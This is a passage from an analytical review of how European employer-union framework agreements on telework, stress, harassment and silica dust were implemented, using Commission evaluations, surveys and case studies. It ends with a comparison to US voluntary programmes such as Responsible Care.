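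The Commission gave several reasons why outcomes varied: the legal status of the national text, the means of enforcing it, the share of workers it covered, how representative the signatories were, the balance of power between them, and how consistently they promoted the result. It did not test these factors against one another, which would have been difficult with 29 countries that differ in all of them at once.

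Its most specific finding concerns bargaining coverage, the share of workers covered by collective agreements. The EU average was then 60%. In member states below that average, implementation had "either been weak, or relied on legislation", except in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg. In those three countries, the partners worked with the government or a public safety agency, though to a lesser extent in Luxembourg. The Commission saw this cooperation as a way of making up for low coverage.

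This is plausible, because an agreement between federations reaches few workplaces if few follow what federations agree. But the finding is imprecise, since the Commission did not name the other countries and "weak, or relied on legislation" describes most outcomes except success by the partners alone. Countries that had joined the EU in 2004 or 2007 often had both low coverage and young bargaining institutions, so inexperience may explain part of the pattern. High coverage also did not guarantee effort. Greece's national agreement included the entire European text and bound all employers, yet the Commission found that the partners had done little to spread it.

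Limited authority within the European federations was a separate problem, because some of their national member confederations take no part in bargaining. According to the Commission, the central employers' associations in the Czech Republic, Germany and the United Kingdom did not negotiate or sign any agreements with the unions or the government between 2000 and 2010, because that is not their role. These associations therefore had no ordinary way to pass down the promise their European organisations had made. But authority alone was not enough. The Commission described Slovenia's unions as an exception among the new member states, with relatively strong authority over their members, yet the Slovenian partners produced only a general commitment that nobody followed up.

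Slovenia had difficulty with the stress agreement because its employers and unions could not agree on how to identify and manage stress. In other countries, too, employers and unions disagreed about whether the way work is organised causes stress, whether stress can be measured, and whether measures against it are worth their cost. The existence of telework had not been in dispute. Poland and Slovenia both passed laws on telework, but neither went further than a declaration on stress.

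Comparing the two evaluations country by country shows a difference between older and newer EU members that the Commission did not mention. Of the 17 countries made up of the pre-2004 members, Iceland and Norway, 16 used broadly the same kind of instrument for stress as for telework. The exception, Luxembourg, went from a binding agreement to recommendations. Among the twelve newer members, only Hungary, Malta and Slovakia stayed the same, and Malta did nothing on either subject. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovenia all changed, while Bulgaria and Estonia moved only because of the new counting rule. Established ways of bargaining seem to have decided the form in western Europe almost regardless of the subject, while in the newer members it depended more on the subject or on what the government was doing at the time.

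### Two verdicts on similar evidence

The Commission concluded that the stress agreement was a significant step forward but had not secured a minimum of protection throughout the EU, a clearly worse verdict than the one on telework. Yet it also wrote that, with few exceptions, countries had used similar instruments for both agreements. By its count, only Malta had no instrument or commitment on stress, while six countries had none on telework.

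The two evaluations differed mainly in the standard they applied. In 2008 the Commission looked mostly at whether national texts contained the right principles. In 2011 it looked at whether every worker had a minimum of protection, which voluntary national texts were always unlikely to provide. The partners had met much of their own objective of raising awareness, but not the Commission's objective.

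Judgements also depended on who was asked. Gute Arbeit reported on a European research consortium's survey of 75 workplace safety experts from employers' associations, unions and public bodies. About 43% of the employers' representatives considered the implementation of the stress agreement effective, compared with 11% of the unionists and just under 13% of the officials. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the officials, who represented neither side in the negotiation, were much closer to the unions' view. Joint reports use wording that both sides can accept, so an evaluation that relies on them can miss a disagreement of this size.

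### Harassment: the first evaluation to question firms

The European social partners adopted their own final report on the harassment agreement, *Implementation of the European autonomous framework agreement on harassment and violence*, in October 2011. The European Commission's evaluation, *Study on the implementation of the autonomous framework agreement on harassment* (2016), came almost five years later.

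The researchers consulted about 155 people, mainly from employers' organisations, unions and ministries. They also surveyed companies online, asking what they had done about harassment and whether they had heard of the agreement or the national texts based on it. Answers to these questions are much better evidence of follow-through than whether a federation has published something. The survey received 400 responses from eight countries, or about 50 per country, which is too few to rank the countries and far too few to compare sectors within them.

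*Report European handling of workplace violence is uneven*, an article in the American workplace safety magazine ISHN, summarised the main findings. Countries differed widely in how they had implemented the agreement and in its effect inside companies. The social partners had turned it into collective agreements in only five countries: Cyprus, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Spain. The French and Luxembourg governments then extended those agreements in their countries to all employers.

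That list differs surprisingly from those in the earlier evaluations. Seven countries had binding collective agreements on telework, five had them on stress and five had collective agreements on harassment, but only Denmark and France are in all three groups. Spain used non-binding guidance for telework and stress before it concluded an agreement on harassment. A country's record on one commitment therefore only moderately predicts what it will do with the next, even if its general style of bargaining changes little.

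### Filing a report and keeping the promise

ETUC, the union confederation, later collected two sets of figures that can be used to check the official accounts. ETUC's *Implementation and follow up of EU Social Dialogue instruments* (2015) lists the countries whose employers and unions had sent a joint final report on each of the first four agreements. Under the same title, Sechi (2015) presented a survey in which 37 union confederations stated whether their country had implemented these agreements. ETUC filled in some of the missing answers for countries that did not reply, and the survey covered a few more countries than the list.

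| Agreement | Countries that sent a joint final report | Countries where it had been implemented, in the unions' view |
|---|---|---|
| Telework (2002) | 23 | 23 |
| Work-related stress (2004) | 24 | 20 |
| Harassment and violence (2007) | 21 | 19 |
| Inclusive labour markets (2010) | 23 | 15 |

The last figure for reports is a count of the countries ETUC named, which does not match the total of 21 printed beside them. Reporting held steady over the four agreements, while implementation, as the unions saw it, fell by a third. The fall may partly be because later agreements had had less time to take effect, and because "implemented" could mean many things for a subject as vague as inclusive labour markets. But in Cyprus, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain, the national partners sent a joint final report on the inclusive labour markets agreement while the unions said nobody had implemented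 it, so counting reports would not have revealed the problem.

A missing report is just as hard to interpret. The Greek and Italian partners sent no final report on stress, although both concluded binding national agreements on it in 2008, the year the European partners adopted their joint report. Spain is missing from the list of reporting countries for harassment, although it was one of only five countries with a collective agreement on the subject. Malta's partners did report on telework, but they said there had been no real implementation because so few people teleworked there.

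Official documents disagree even about who kept the simplest part of the promise, which was to report. The Commission's stress evaluation lists six countries without a report (Bulgaria, Estonia, Greece, Italy, Lithuania and Malta) in three places, but leaves out Greece and Italy in another. ETUC lists five countries without a report, because it counts Bulgaria as having reported. The Commission also wrote in 2011 that Malta's partners had not reported on telework, contradicting its own 2008 evaluation. Late submissions may explain some of these differences.

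Sechi's survey is inconsistent about Luxembourg, which it lists both among the countries that had implemented all four agreements and among those that had not implemented the one on stress. Its results also differ from the Commission's. Portuguese unions answered that their country had not implemented the telework agreement, while the Commission counted Portugal's labour code as implementation. Both answers fit the facts, because Portugal had rules on telework but its employers and unions had not produced them. The Romanian answer was that none of the agreements had been implemented, although the Commission had listed a binding national agreement on stress. That agreement was for 2007 to 2010, and ETUC did not begin its survey until 2013, so the rules may have lapsed by then.

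Country tables like these are most reliable on points an outsider can verify, such as whether a text exists, when the partners signed it and whom it binds. They become less reliable as the points get closer to workplace practice. The Czech government told the Commission that its labour code fully implemented the telework agreement. The Commission could correct this by reading the code, which left out most of the provisions, but it had no similar way to check British employers' positive feedback on their brochure.

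The Commission also had little power over countries that sent no reports. In 2011 it called reporting "a minimum requirement" and said it was especially concerned about the countries that had failed to report on both telework and stress. Of the six countries it had named for not reporting on stress, Italy reported on both of the next two agreements, Bulgaria reported on one, and Estonia, Greece, Lithuania and Malta reported on neither.

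## What country case studies and workplace surveys add

The Commission's evaluations could show whether a country had adopted a text, but seldom what happened afterwards. Researchers tried to find out by interviewing the officials who were supposed to carry out the agreements, and the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, asked employers what they do about stress. For one agreement, on crystalline silica dust, there are also figures from thousands of sites.

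### Prosser's interviews in four countries

The most detailed case study is Prosser's (2009) University of Warwick doctoral thesis, *The implementation of 'new phase' European social dialogue agreements and texts*, which followed the telework and stress agreements in Belgium, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. He conducted 42 interviews between September 2006 and January 2008, mainly with officials of employers' organisations and unions. He also looked separately at banking and local government in every country except the Czech Republic.

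Prosser separated formal implementation from real effect and tested the formal side in two ways. The first test was whether the partners had adopted anything within three years. Nearly all had, although three of the telework texts were slightly late. The second was whether they had used their country's normal way of regulating work, as the agreements require. Belgium's private sector and the Czech Republic passed, while Denmark and the UK did much less well. Danish employers and unions normally make rules in industry-level agreements, but many industries never adopted one to carry out the European texts. British officials could not agree on what the normal way was, because the UK relies on a mixture of company-level bargaining and law.

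The requirement to follow national practice is weaker than it looks. Prosser found that the Danish state, rather than employers and unions, had traditionally regulated stress, so it was unclear what form the stress agreement should take there. Many organisations that had signed up to the European agreements had no regular role in bargaining at home. In some newer member states, customary procedures were still developing.

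Prosser judged the agreements' real effect by asking whether they added anything to existing rules and whether they were likely to reach workplaces. The table summarizes his findings on how far the agreements reached.

| Country | Used its normal procedure? | What reached employers |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (private sector) | Yes | Rules binding on all of them |
| Czech Republic | Yes | Binding rules, but few company policies |
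| Denmark | Only in some industries | Binding agreements in those industries, and several company policies |
| United Kingdom | No | Guidelines that bound nobody |

The Czech partners did better than the Danish ones on form, but the Danish texts led to more policies at lower levels, which Prosser attributed to the large share of Danish workers and firms that belong to unions and employers' associations. The Czech result also looks weaker because the Commission had found that the Czech labour code left out most of the telework agreement.

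Prosser based his claims about workplaces on inference from interviews and documents, without surveying firms, and he calls the effect on firms "hypothesized" in his thesis. His findings on national and industry-level rules are stronger because the officials he interviewed had often helped write those rules.

The telework agreement added new rules in most of the countries and industries Prosser studied. The stress agreement added very little, partly because most countries already had rules on stress. The wording also mattered. The telework agreement stated duties clearly, but several national organisations told Prosser they could not work out what the stress agreement obliged anyone to do.

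Prosser found a similar contrast between two texts on lifelong learning. One covered the whole economy and had almost no effect, partly because national members had no duty to implement it. The other, a declaration for the European banking industry, was also vague and covered ground that was already regulated, but it had more influence on banking rules in Belgium and Denmark. He thinks this is because it was aimed directly at the people who negotiate for banks and their staff. The distance between those who sign a promise and those who must carry it out seems to matter, although two texts are limited evidence.

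In a later article, *The implementation of the telework and work-related stress agreements*, Prosser (2011) called the results "piecemeal" and saw them as a sign that the European social dialogue was retreating as a way of regulating social policy. "Piecemeal" fits his evidence well, but whether there was a retreat depends on what would have happened without the agreements. His thesis compared them with the directives of the 1990s, which reliably put new rules into national law. For stress, however, a directive may not have been possible. According to Gute Arbeit, Commission officials at first indicated that they wanted two directives, one on psychosocial strain and one on bullying, but employers resisted and only the agreement remained.

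### Why some countries did more than others

Prosser found no support for earlier researchers' expectation that formal implementation works best where national, industry and company bargaining are closely coordinated. The Czech Republic passed his tests despite having little coordination, and highly coordinated Denmark partly failed them. Coordination did help below the national level, where non-binding Danish guidelines led to several binding industry agreements and the British brochure did not.

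Prosser concluded that an agreement's subject mattered more than bargaining institutions, and that agreements had the most effect where few rules existed beforehand. This explains why the telework agreement did better than the one on stress. It cannot explain why six countries had done nothing about telework by the time of the Commission's evaluation, since most of Europe had started with few rules on it. Four of the six, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, belong to the Baltic and Mediterranean groups, which Prosser did not have the money or time to include. His sample contained none of the six, so bargaining institutions may matter more than it suggests.

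*A new mode of European regulation*, a study of the telework agreement in Denmark, Sweden, Germany, Hungary and the UK, also found that implementation often departed from national custom. It attributes this to the character of the agreement and to a continuing power struggle between unions, employers and the state. Norway, which was not in the study, fits that explanation because unions there wanted a binding agreement and employers refused. Hungary fits it less well because its government legislated, with support from unions and employers, to make up for the limited reach of collective agreements.

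Niforou compared Spain and the UK in *The role of trade unions in the implementation of autonomous framework agreements* and found that the importance unions gave telework shaped both the form of implementation they sought and what they did about it at lower levels. Niforou was more hopeful than Prosser about texts that no court enforces. They can serve as guides to good practice, and their European origin may give them some weight if a dispute reaches an employment tribunal. But Niforou warned that the protection can be "largely symbolic" without active local unions.

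Union strength alone cannot easily explain the Swedish case. Sweden has some of Europe's strongest unions, yet few private industries took up the national telework guidelines, partly because some negotiators saw no need for rules. This is compatible with Niforou's point about the importance unions attach to a subject, but it means strong unions do not automatically take an interest.

Employers can also block a commitment where institutions and unions are both fairly strong. Prosser grouped Germany with Denmark, among countries where coordinated bargaining should help put a national text into practice at lower levels, but Germany had almost no national text on stress. Gute Arbeit reported that, at nearly the same time as the European agreement, the German employers' confederation published a paper that played down the problem and treated it as a matter for individuals. The confederation also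 rejected binding agreements and the systematic inclusion of mental strain in risk assessments. Gute Arbeit is a union magazine and hardly neutral, but the Commission also found no national dialogue on stress in Germany.

None of these explanations covers every country, and they may work better in combination. In Belgium the telework agreement became binding although few people had much interest in the subject, because national agreements there become binding more or less routinely. Denmark has no such mechanism at national level, so the outcome depended on whether negotiators in each industry cared. A country apparently needs either a procedure that works even when few people care or someone with influence who wants the result, and Germany had neither for the stress agreement.

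### France orders its large firms to negotiate

Under a procedure like Belgium's, French employers and unions signed a national agreement on stress, and the government extended it to all employers. Firms did little with it at first. In EU-OSHA's 2009 survey, fewer than a fifth of French workplaces had a procedure for dealing with stress, which put France 22nd of the 28 countries the Commission compared. The survey came soon after the agreement, so it may have been too early to show an effect, but the Commission also thought the French employers and unions had done little to raise awareness.

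Eurofound's *Agreements on work-related stress under scrutiny* (2011) describes how the government then intervened after a series of suicides at France Telecom and other companies. In 2009 the labour minister, Xavier Darcos, announced that companies with more than 1,000 employees must deal with stress urgently. In April 2011 the ministry presented an analysis of 234 company agreements covering more than a million employees.

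The pressure had an effect, judging by the number of agreements. Xavier Bertrand, the minister at the time of the analysis, counted 600 agreements or action plans in large companies. But about two years after the announcement, only half of the companies concerned were drawing up a plan or negotiating, and Bertrand asked officials to write to the others.

Four out of five agreements only described how the company would diagnose its problems, or only assessed risks and named the people who should help prevent them. None contained a complete prevention programme.

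| What the ministry found | Share of the agreements |
|---|---|
| Training for managers is an area for action | 87% |
| The organisation of work is an area for action | 60% |
| Indicators play a role in the preparatory phase | 49% |
| Some form of communication with employees | 24% |
| The existing health and safety committee steers the work | under 10% |

The agreements prioritised manager training over changes to workloads or deadlines, which are harder to make, even though the risk they named most often was workload, time pressure and work-life balance taken together. Nine out of ten agreements set up a new steering group instead of using the committees that French law already provided. The ministry pointed out that these agreements rarely defined how the new group related to the existing committees, and that usually nobody would evaluate the group's work. The managers' union CFE-CGC called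 this a "manipulative concept of social dialogue". Bertrand himself accepted that many agreements were "cosmetic", but argued that the situation in France was changing.

The government had asked companies to negotiate, and the result was largely negotiation rather than changes to work. An agreement on a method met the demand with little effort, which particularly suited companies in a hurry, and officials could count it. Companies would have found it harder to meet a requirement to change work schedules or reduce workloads. The analysis cannot show how much stress fell, and diagnosis is a reasonable first step, so some of the weak agreements may have led to real changes later.

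According to the ministry, the most successful agreements came from firms with a tradition of negotiating with unions, strong commitment from the chief executive or the board, a practical approach and earlier workplace health initiatives. Those firms were the most likely to have acted anyway. The pressure may have made the most difference at companies that would otherwise have produced nothing, even if their documents were poor.

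The French case supports the view that a credible demand from government makes firms act faster than an agreement between federations, even a binding one. But the suicides also damaged the reputation of large employers, so the case does not isolate the effect of the threat of law.

### What employers told EU-OSHA

Company agreements don't show what happens in practice, and France is only one country. The best source on practice across Europe is the European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks (ESENER), which EU-OSHA has carried out four times. The 2009 wave included about 36,000 telephone interviews with managers and workers' representatives in 31 countries. The survey covered 49,320 workplaces in 2014 and 45,420 in 2019, according to *The relationship between workplace risk assessments and measures to manage psychosocial risks*. EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European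 Survey of Enterprises* reports that the latest wave, in 2024, covered just over 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries.

The European Commission used the 2009 results in an annex to its evaluation of the stress agreement. The share of workplaces with a procedure for dealing with stress ranged from 68% in Sweden to 6% in Greece. It was above a third in only eight countries: Sweden, the UK, Ireland, Finland, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium.

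These figures match the legal force of the national texts poorly. Six of the eight leading countries had relied on guidelines or recommendations. Belgium had a binding agreement, but it dated from 1999, and Denmark's covered only the public sector. Greece, in last place, had a national agreement that bound every employer, though it was only about a year old. The UK came second, even though Prosser found that the European texts bound nobody there. British employers already had stress standards from the national safety regulator.

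Employers and unions in Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria had reported no action on the agreement, yet workplaces there ranked tenth, twelfth and thirteenth for having procedures, ahead of those in Italy, Austria, Spain, France and Germany. Either something other than the agreement produced these procedures, or managers in different countries meant different things by "procedure". ERR News' *Only 13.5% of organizations in Estonia have action plan* reports a later ESENER result that places Estonia among the lowest in Europe for action plans. The two rankings need not contradict each other, since they measure different things, but they show how much a country's position can depend on the wording of the question.

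A formal procedure is also an incomplete measure of what firms do. The Commission looked at workplaces that had changed how they organised work and had taken at least one other step, such as training, in the previous three years. Germany, Portugal and the Czech Republic did noticeably better on this measure than on procedures, where the Czech Republic had ranked second from last.

Among workplaces with at least 20 employees, EU-OSHA found that the share with an action plan against stress rose from 33% in 2019 to 39% in 2024, and the share with a procedure against bullying or harassment rose from 45% to 55%. Among those that deal with difficult members of the public, the share with a procedure against threats and assaults by customers or patients fell from 51% to 46%. The 2007 harassment agreement covered both harassment and violence, so it can hardly explain why, more than a decade later,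 procedures against harassment became more common and procedures against violence less common.

Employees have also had less say. According to EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns*, the share of workplaces that involved employees in designing measures against stress and similar risks fell from 61% in 2019 to 55% in 2024. The European stress agreement requires employers to involve workers or their representatives in carrying out such measures. On this evidence, fewer firms follow one of the agreement's main principles, even though more have a plan.

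### The reasons managers give

In 2024, 87% of workplaces in the EU reported that legal obligations were a major reason for managing health and safety. Employees' expectations came second, and avoiding fines from labour inspectors came third. Large workplaces cited the law more often than small ones. But frequent inspections cannot explain the fear of being caught, because the share of workplaces inspected in the previous three years fell from 49% in 2014 to 40% in 2024.

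Managers' stated motives are not always a good guide to what they do. In Denmark, 68% named the law as a major reason for addressing health and safety, compared with 97% in both Sweden and Portugal. In 2009, Sweden had ranked first for stress procedures, Denmark sixth and Portugal 25th. The question about motives also covered health and safety in general, rather than stress in particular.

Comparing workplaces within countries gives better evidence. *Drivers and barriers for psychosocial risk management* (Milczarek and Irastorza, 2012) analysed the 2009 survey while holding size, industry, country and legal status constant. Workplaces that considered legal requirements important were more likely to have procedures for stress. Requests from employees were also a strong predictor, especially of one-off measures. Very few managers said absenteeism had prompted them to act, but those who did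 were much more likely to have procedures and to have taken many measures. Many firms seem to respond only once stress has visible effects.

The typical obstacle for workplaces that did nothing about stress was a lack of technical support and guidance, whereas workplaces already dealing with it mentioned the sensitivity of the subject or a lack of resources. This supports the capacity explanation, at least for firms that have not started. Guidance alone may be of limited use later, since 35% of the firms that had already used outside help said they still needed more.

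*Management of psychosocial risks in European workplaces* (van den Heuvel, Bakhuys Roozebom and colleagues, 2018), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, comes closest to showing whether the stress agreement worked. The researchers used the 2014 survey to count the procedures and measures each workplace had. They then added information about its country, including whether employers and unions had made joint efforts and what instruments they had used to implement the agreement. Workplaces did more in countries where these efforts and instruments were stronger.

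However, those countries were also richer, and their cultures tended to score as less hierarchical and more at ease with uncertainty on a well-known set of national measures. All these factors were about equally strongly related to what workplaces did, and strongly related to one another, so van den Heuvel and colleagues could not tell which mattered most. Management's commitment to health and safety in general was much more strongly related to what workplaces did than any national factor was.

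More waves of the same survey would not solve this problem. The first wave took place in 2009, nearly five years after the European partners signed the agreement, so there is no baseline. Every EU country received the agreement at the same time, so there is no comparable group without it. The Commission noted that the leading countries had all built on existing initiatives, and these could have produced high figures by themselves. The questions and the minimum workplace size also changed between 2009 and the later waves. In addition, respondents were describing their own organisations.

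A better design would have compared groups of employers within one country. Denmark adopted a new agreement on stress for its public sector, while private employers relied on existing arrangements. If a survey had covered both groups before and after, a larger rise among public employers would have been reasonable evidence that the agreement had an effect.

Lawmakers have meanwhile returned to the subject. Agence Europe's *Psychosocial risks at work* reported that the Commission was considering whether to cover these risks in legislation planned for the end of 2026. It also reported that Estelle Ceulemans, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, wanted to require companies to assess the risks every year and draw up an action plan.

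### Silica: site-by-site reporting

The silica agreement avoids one weakness of the others, because it involves asking individual sites what they have done. Fine crystalline silica dust can cause lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. The industries concerned and the trade unions signed the agreement in April 2006 and set up a joint council, called NEPSI, to oversee it.

NEPSI's *Reporting* explains that sites report every two years through an online system that gives them all the same instructions. The industry associations combine the answers into totals and pass these to the council, which includes both employers and unions. The council then publishes a summary for the Commission and national authorities. NEPSI (2012) called this system, together with its permanent council and secretariat, a key strength compared with other European agreements. NEPSI was praising its own work,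 but the praise is justified, since the telework agreement had nothing similar.

*2020 Report of Implementation* (Lumen, 2020) gives the results since 2008. The table shows all eight indicators for three of the seven reporting years. The shares of sites are recalculated from the site counts.

| | 2008 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that reported | 4,607 | 5,951 | 8,795 |
| Share of all sites | 90% | 83% | 85% |
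| Employees who may be exposed to silica dust | 39.8% | 40.1% | 43.1% |
| Covered by a risk assessment | 88.1% | 93.1% | 97.2% |
| Covered by dust monitoring | 64.6% | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| Need health checks for silicosis, according to the risk assessment | 39.0% | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Covered by general health checks | 87.5% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| Covered by health checks for silicosis | 34.7% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
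| Trained in general principles | 75.0% | 88.1% | 94.2% |
| Trained with guidance sheets for specific tasks | 42.8% | 65.1% | 74.7% |

A response rate of around 85% is very high for a voluntary scheme, and several indicators improved a lot. Training with the agreement's own task sheets rose by 32 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the agreement itself had an effect, because sites would have had little reason to use the sheets without it.

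Some of the published figures need correcting. The official response rates for 2008, 2010 and 2012 are 93%, 98% and 97%, but the site counts published beside them work out to 90%, 86% and 87%. Participation therefore slipped by a few points after 2012, rather than collapsing as the official rates suggest. The 2020 report also concludes that all the key indicators were improving, although coverage by general health checks had fallen from 91.4% to 90.6% since 2018.

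The percentages also depend on which companies report. Three new sectors joined for the 2020 report, some large companies left, and companies without silica dust tended to stop reporting. The number of employees covered fell by almost a fifth in two years. The dust monitoring figure rose from 79% to 86% between 2018 and 2020. If it is a share of exposed workers, as it appears to be, the number of people monitored fell by roughly 8,000 over the same period. Part of the improvement, though not necessarily all of it, therefore comes from a change in which companies reported.

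The sites supply the data, their own associations add it up, and the joint council approves the result. NEPSI's description of the process includes no outside audit. Union members on the council have reason to be sceptical, but they see totals for whole industries, so they can't identify a badly run site. The system can therefore show where an industry is falling behind, but it puts little pressure on any single company.

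None of the eight indicators measures how much dust workers breathe. Monitoring coverage records whether anyone took measurements, not what they found. NEPSI's members knew they lacked evidence on results and planned a project to gather it, but NEPSI (2014) reported that a shortage of funds had prevented it from going ahead.

*Exposure to Quartz in Finnish Workplaces Declined during the First Six Years* (Tuomi, Linnainmaa and Pennanen, 2018) used air samples that hygienists had taken close to workers' faces. Average exposure to quartz, the most common form of crystalline silica, fell every year from 2006 to 2013. It did not improve between 2013 and 2017, while NEPSI's Europe-wide indicators for risk assessment and monitoring kept rising. This is a clear example of how procedures can keep improving after the outcome has levelled off, although one country cannot represent all of Europe and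 the samples came from firms that had called in the hygienists.

The earlier fall is hard to credit to the agreement alone, because Finland cut its legal limit for quartz from 0.2 to 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre in 2007. Tuomi and colleagues thought the agreement and the lower limit had been successful together. Silicosis cases showed no trend between 2005 and 2014, but this is weak evidence about either measure because the disease often takes more than ten years to develop.

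The review *Occupational cancer burden* reports that silica exposure was also declining over the long term in many places, and that the agreement still does not cover construction and agriculture. In Finland, it did not cover five of the ten most exposed occupations.

Industrial minerals producers have a better basis for an evaluation than the other industries. They began collecting dust measurements in 1999 or 2000, several years before the agreement, and Utrecht University has helped manage the data since 2006. By August 2022 the collection held almost 35,000 quartz measurements, according to *Meteorological conditions hardly influence measurement strategy and measured respirable dust*. It has a baseline, measured exposure levels and help from outside scientists, which are most of what the NEPSI indicators lack, but it covers only one of the signatory industries.

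The EU eventually legislated despite the voluntary agreement. In December 2017 it adopted Directive 2017/2398, which set a binding exposure limit of 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre and gave member states until January 2020 to apply it. The limit was not especially strict. Tuomi and colleagues counted 13 EU countries that already had the same limit for quartz, and the EU's own scientific committee had recommended one below 0.05. But a legal limit gives employers a good reason to measure dust, and the rise in monitoring between 2018 and 2020 was the largest since reporting began. Either the new limit or the change in which firms reported could explain that rise.

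## Measured results of voluntary programmes in other industries

NEPSI's figures covered only industries that had signed the silica agreement, so nobody could tell whether other workplaces had improved just as much. American environmental programmes allow that comparison. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The rule applies whether or not a plant's owner belongs to a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members, and each plant's releases before and after its owner joins.

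### The self-selection problem

Simply comparing members with non-members can still mislead, because firms choose whether to join. Suppose 50 chemical plants already plan to install equipment that will cut their pollution by 10% this year, while 50 others will cut theirs by only 2%. A voluntary programme attracts 40 plants from the first group and 10 from the second. Its members then cut pollution by 8.4% on average and non-members by 3.6%, even though the programme had no effect. Conversely, if dirty plants with few cheap ways to cut pollution join to improve their reputation, members may look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them.

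Researchers can reduce this bias, but each method needs an assumption. A fixed-effects model compares each plant with itself over time. This removes permanent differences between plants, but only plants that join or leave provide evidence about the effect of membership. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members over the same years, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Matching pairs each member with a non-member that has similar recorded characteristics. An instrumental variable is something that made a firm more likely to join but could not have affected the plant's pollution in any other way, and good ones are hard to find.

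### Responsible Care before outside audits

The most studied programme is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's main trade association adopted in the late 1980s and made a condition of membership. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

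*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described how little the programme could enforce. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require any particular level of emissions. Firms had to reduce waste continuously, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year, every firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

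Outsiders struggled to get information from members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Of these plants, 58% responded, and 17% of those that responded answered all nine questions, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the exercise two years later, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

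King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar firms.

On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical year-to-year variation. It was not statistically significant in the fixed-effects model, where the estimate came only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990.

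A second test used the years before the programme as a baseline. The yearly percentage cut in emissions was about 11 points larger after 1990 than before among non-members, and less than 2 points larger among members. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before. That is true of whole firms, but their figures for individual plants show that members' yearly cuts were 6 to 11 points larger after 1990, depending on the model, which was still a smaller gain than the 13 to 19 points for non-members. The baseline covers only 1987 to 1989, and King and Lenox had to estimate the size of many plants in the earlier years.

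The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Any member could truthfully have reported large reductions, and evaluators relying on members' reports would probably have judged the programme a success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to deal with self-selection more directly by using pressure on a firm's other plants as an instrumental variable for membership. For example, if officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so an unusual change in pollution at the Louisiana plant is evidence about the programme's effect.

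An early draft covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction in pollution on average, and some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7–9%. The final version covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year over the same period.

In the draft's raw data, however, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell faster among members (11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000) than among non-members (2.6%). The finding that the programme increased pollution therefore depends heavily on the correction for self-selection. That correction would fail if, for example, pressure in New Jersey led Dow to move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, because pollution there would rise for a reason unrelated to Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested their instruments statistically,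 but such tests cannot rule this out. There is fairly good evidence that the early programme failed to reduce pollution, since two different methods agree on it, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again with an instrumental variable. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching gave a smaller estimate of 0.66, or about 15% from the same starting point. Accidents fell under both methods, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

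A programme with no audits or sanctions could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution. Members had their own reason to follow good safety advice, because an explosion could destroy their plant, whereas their neighbours bore most of the harm from emissions. The programme also appears to have protected the industry's reputation, so firms could gain from it without polluting less. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body.

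### What compulsory audits changed

The association tightened the programme in 2002. By then, government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a trade article cited in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). From 2005, every member had to hire an accredited outside auditor to examine its headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had to complete the first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

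Responsible Care's audit requirement is a useful test of whether audits matter, because all members had to accept audits on roughly the same timetable, rather than only the keenest firms volunteering for them. Firms still chose whether to join Responsible Care, but most had joined before audits were required.

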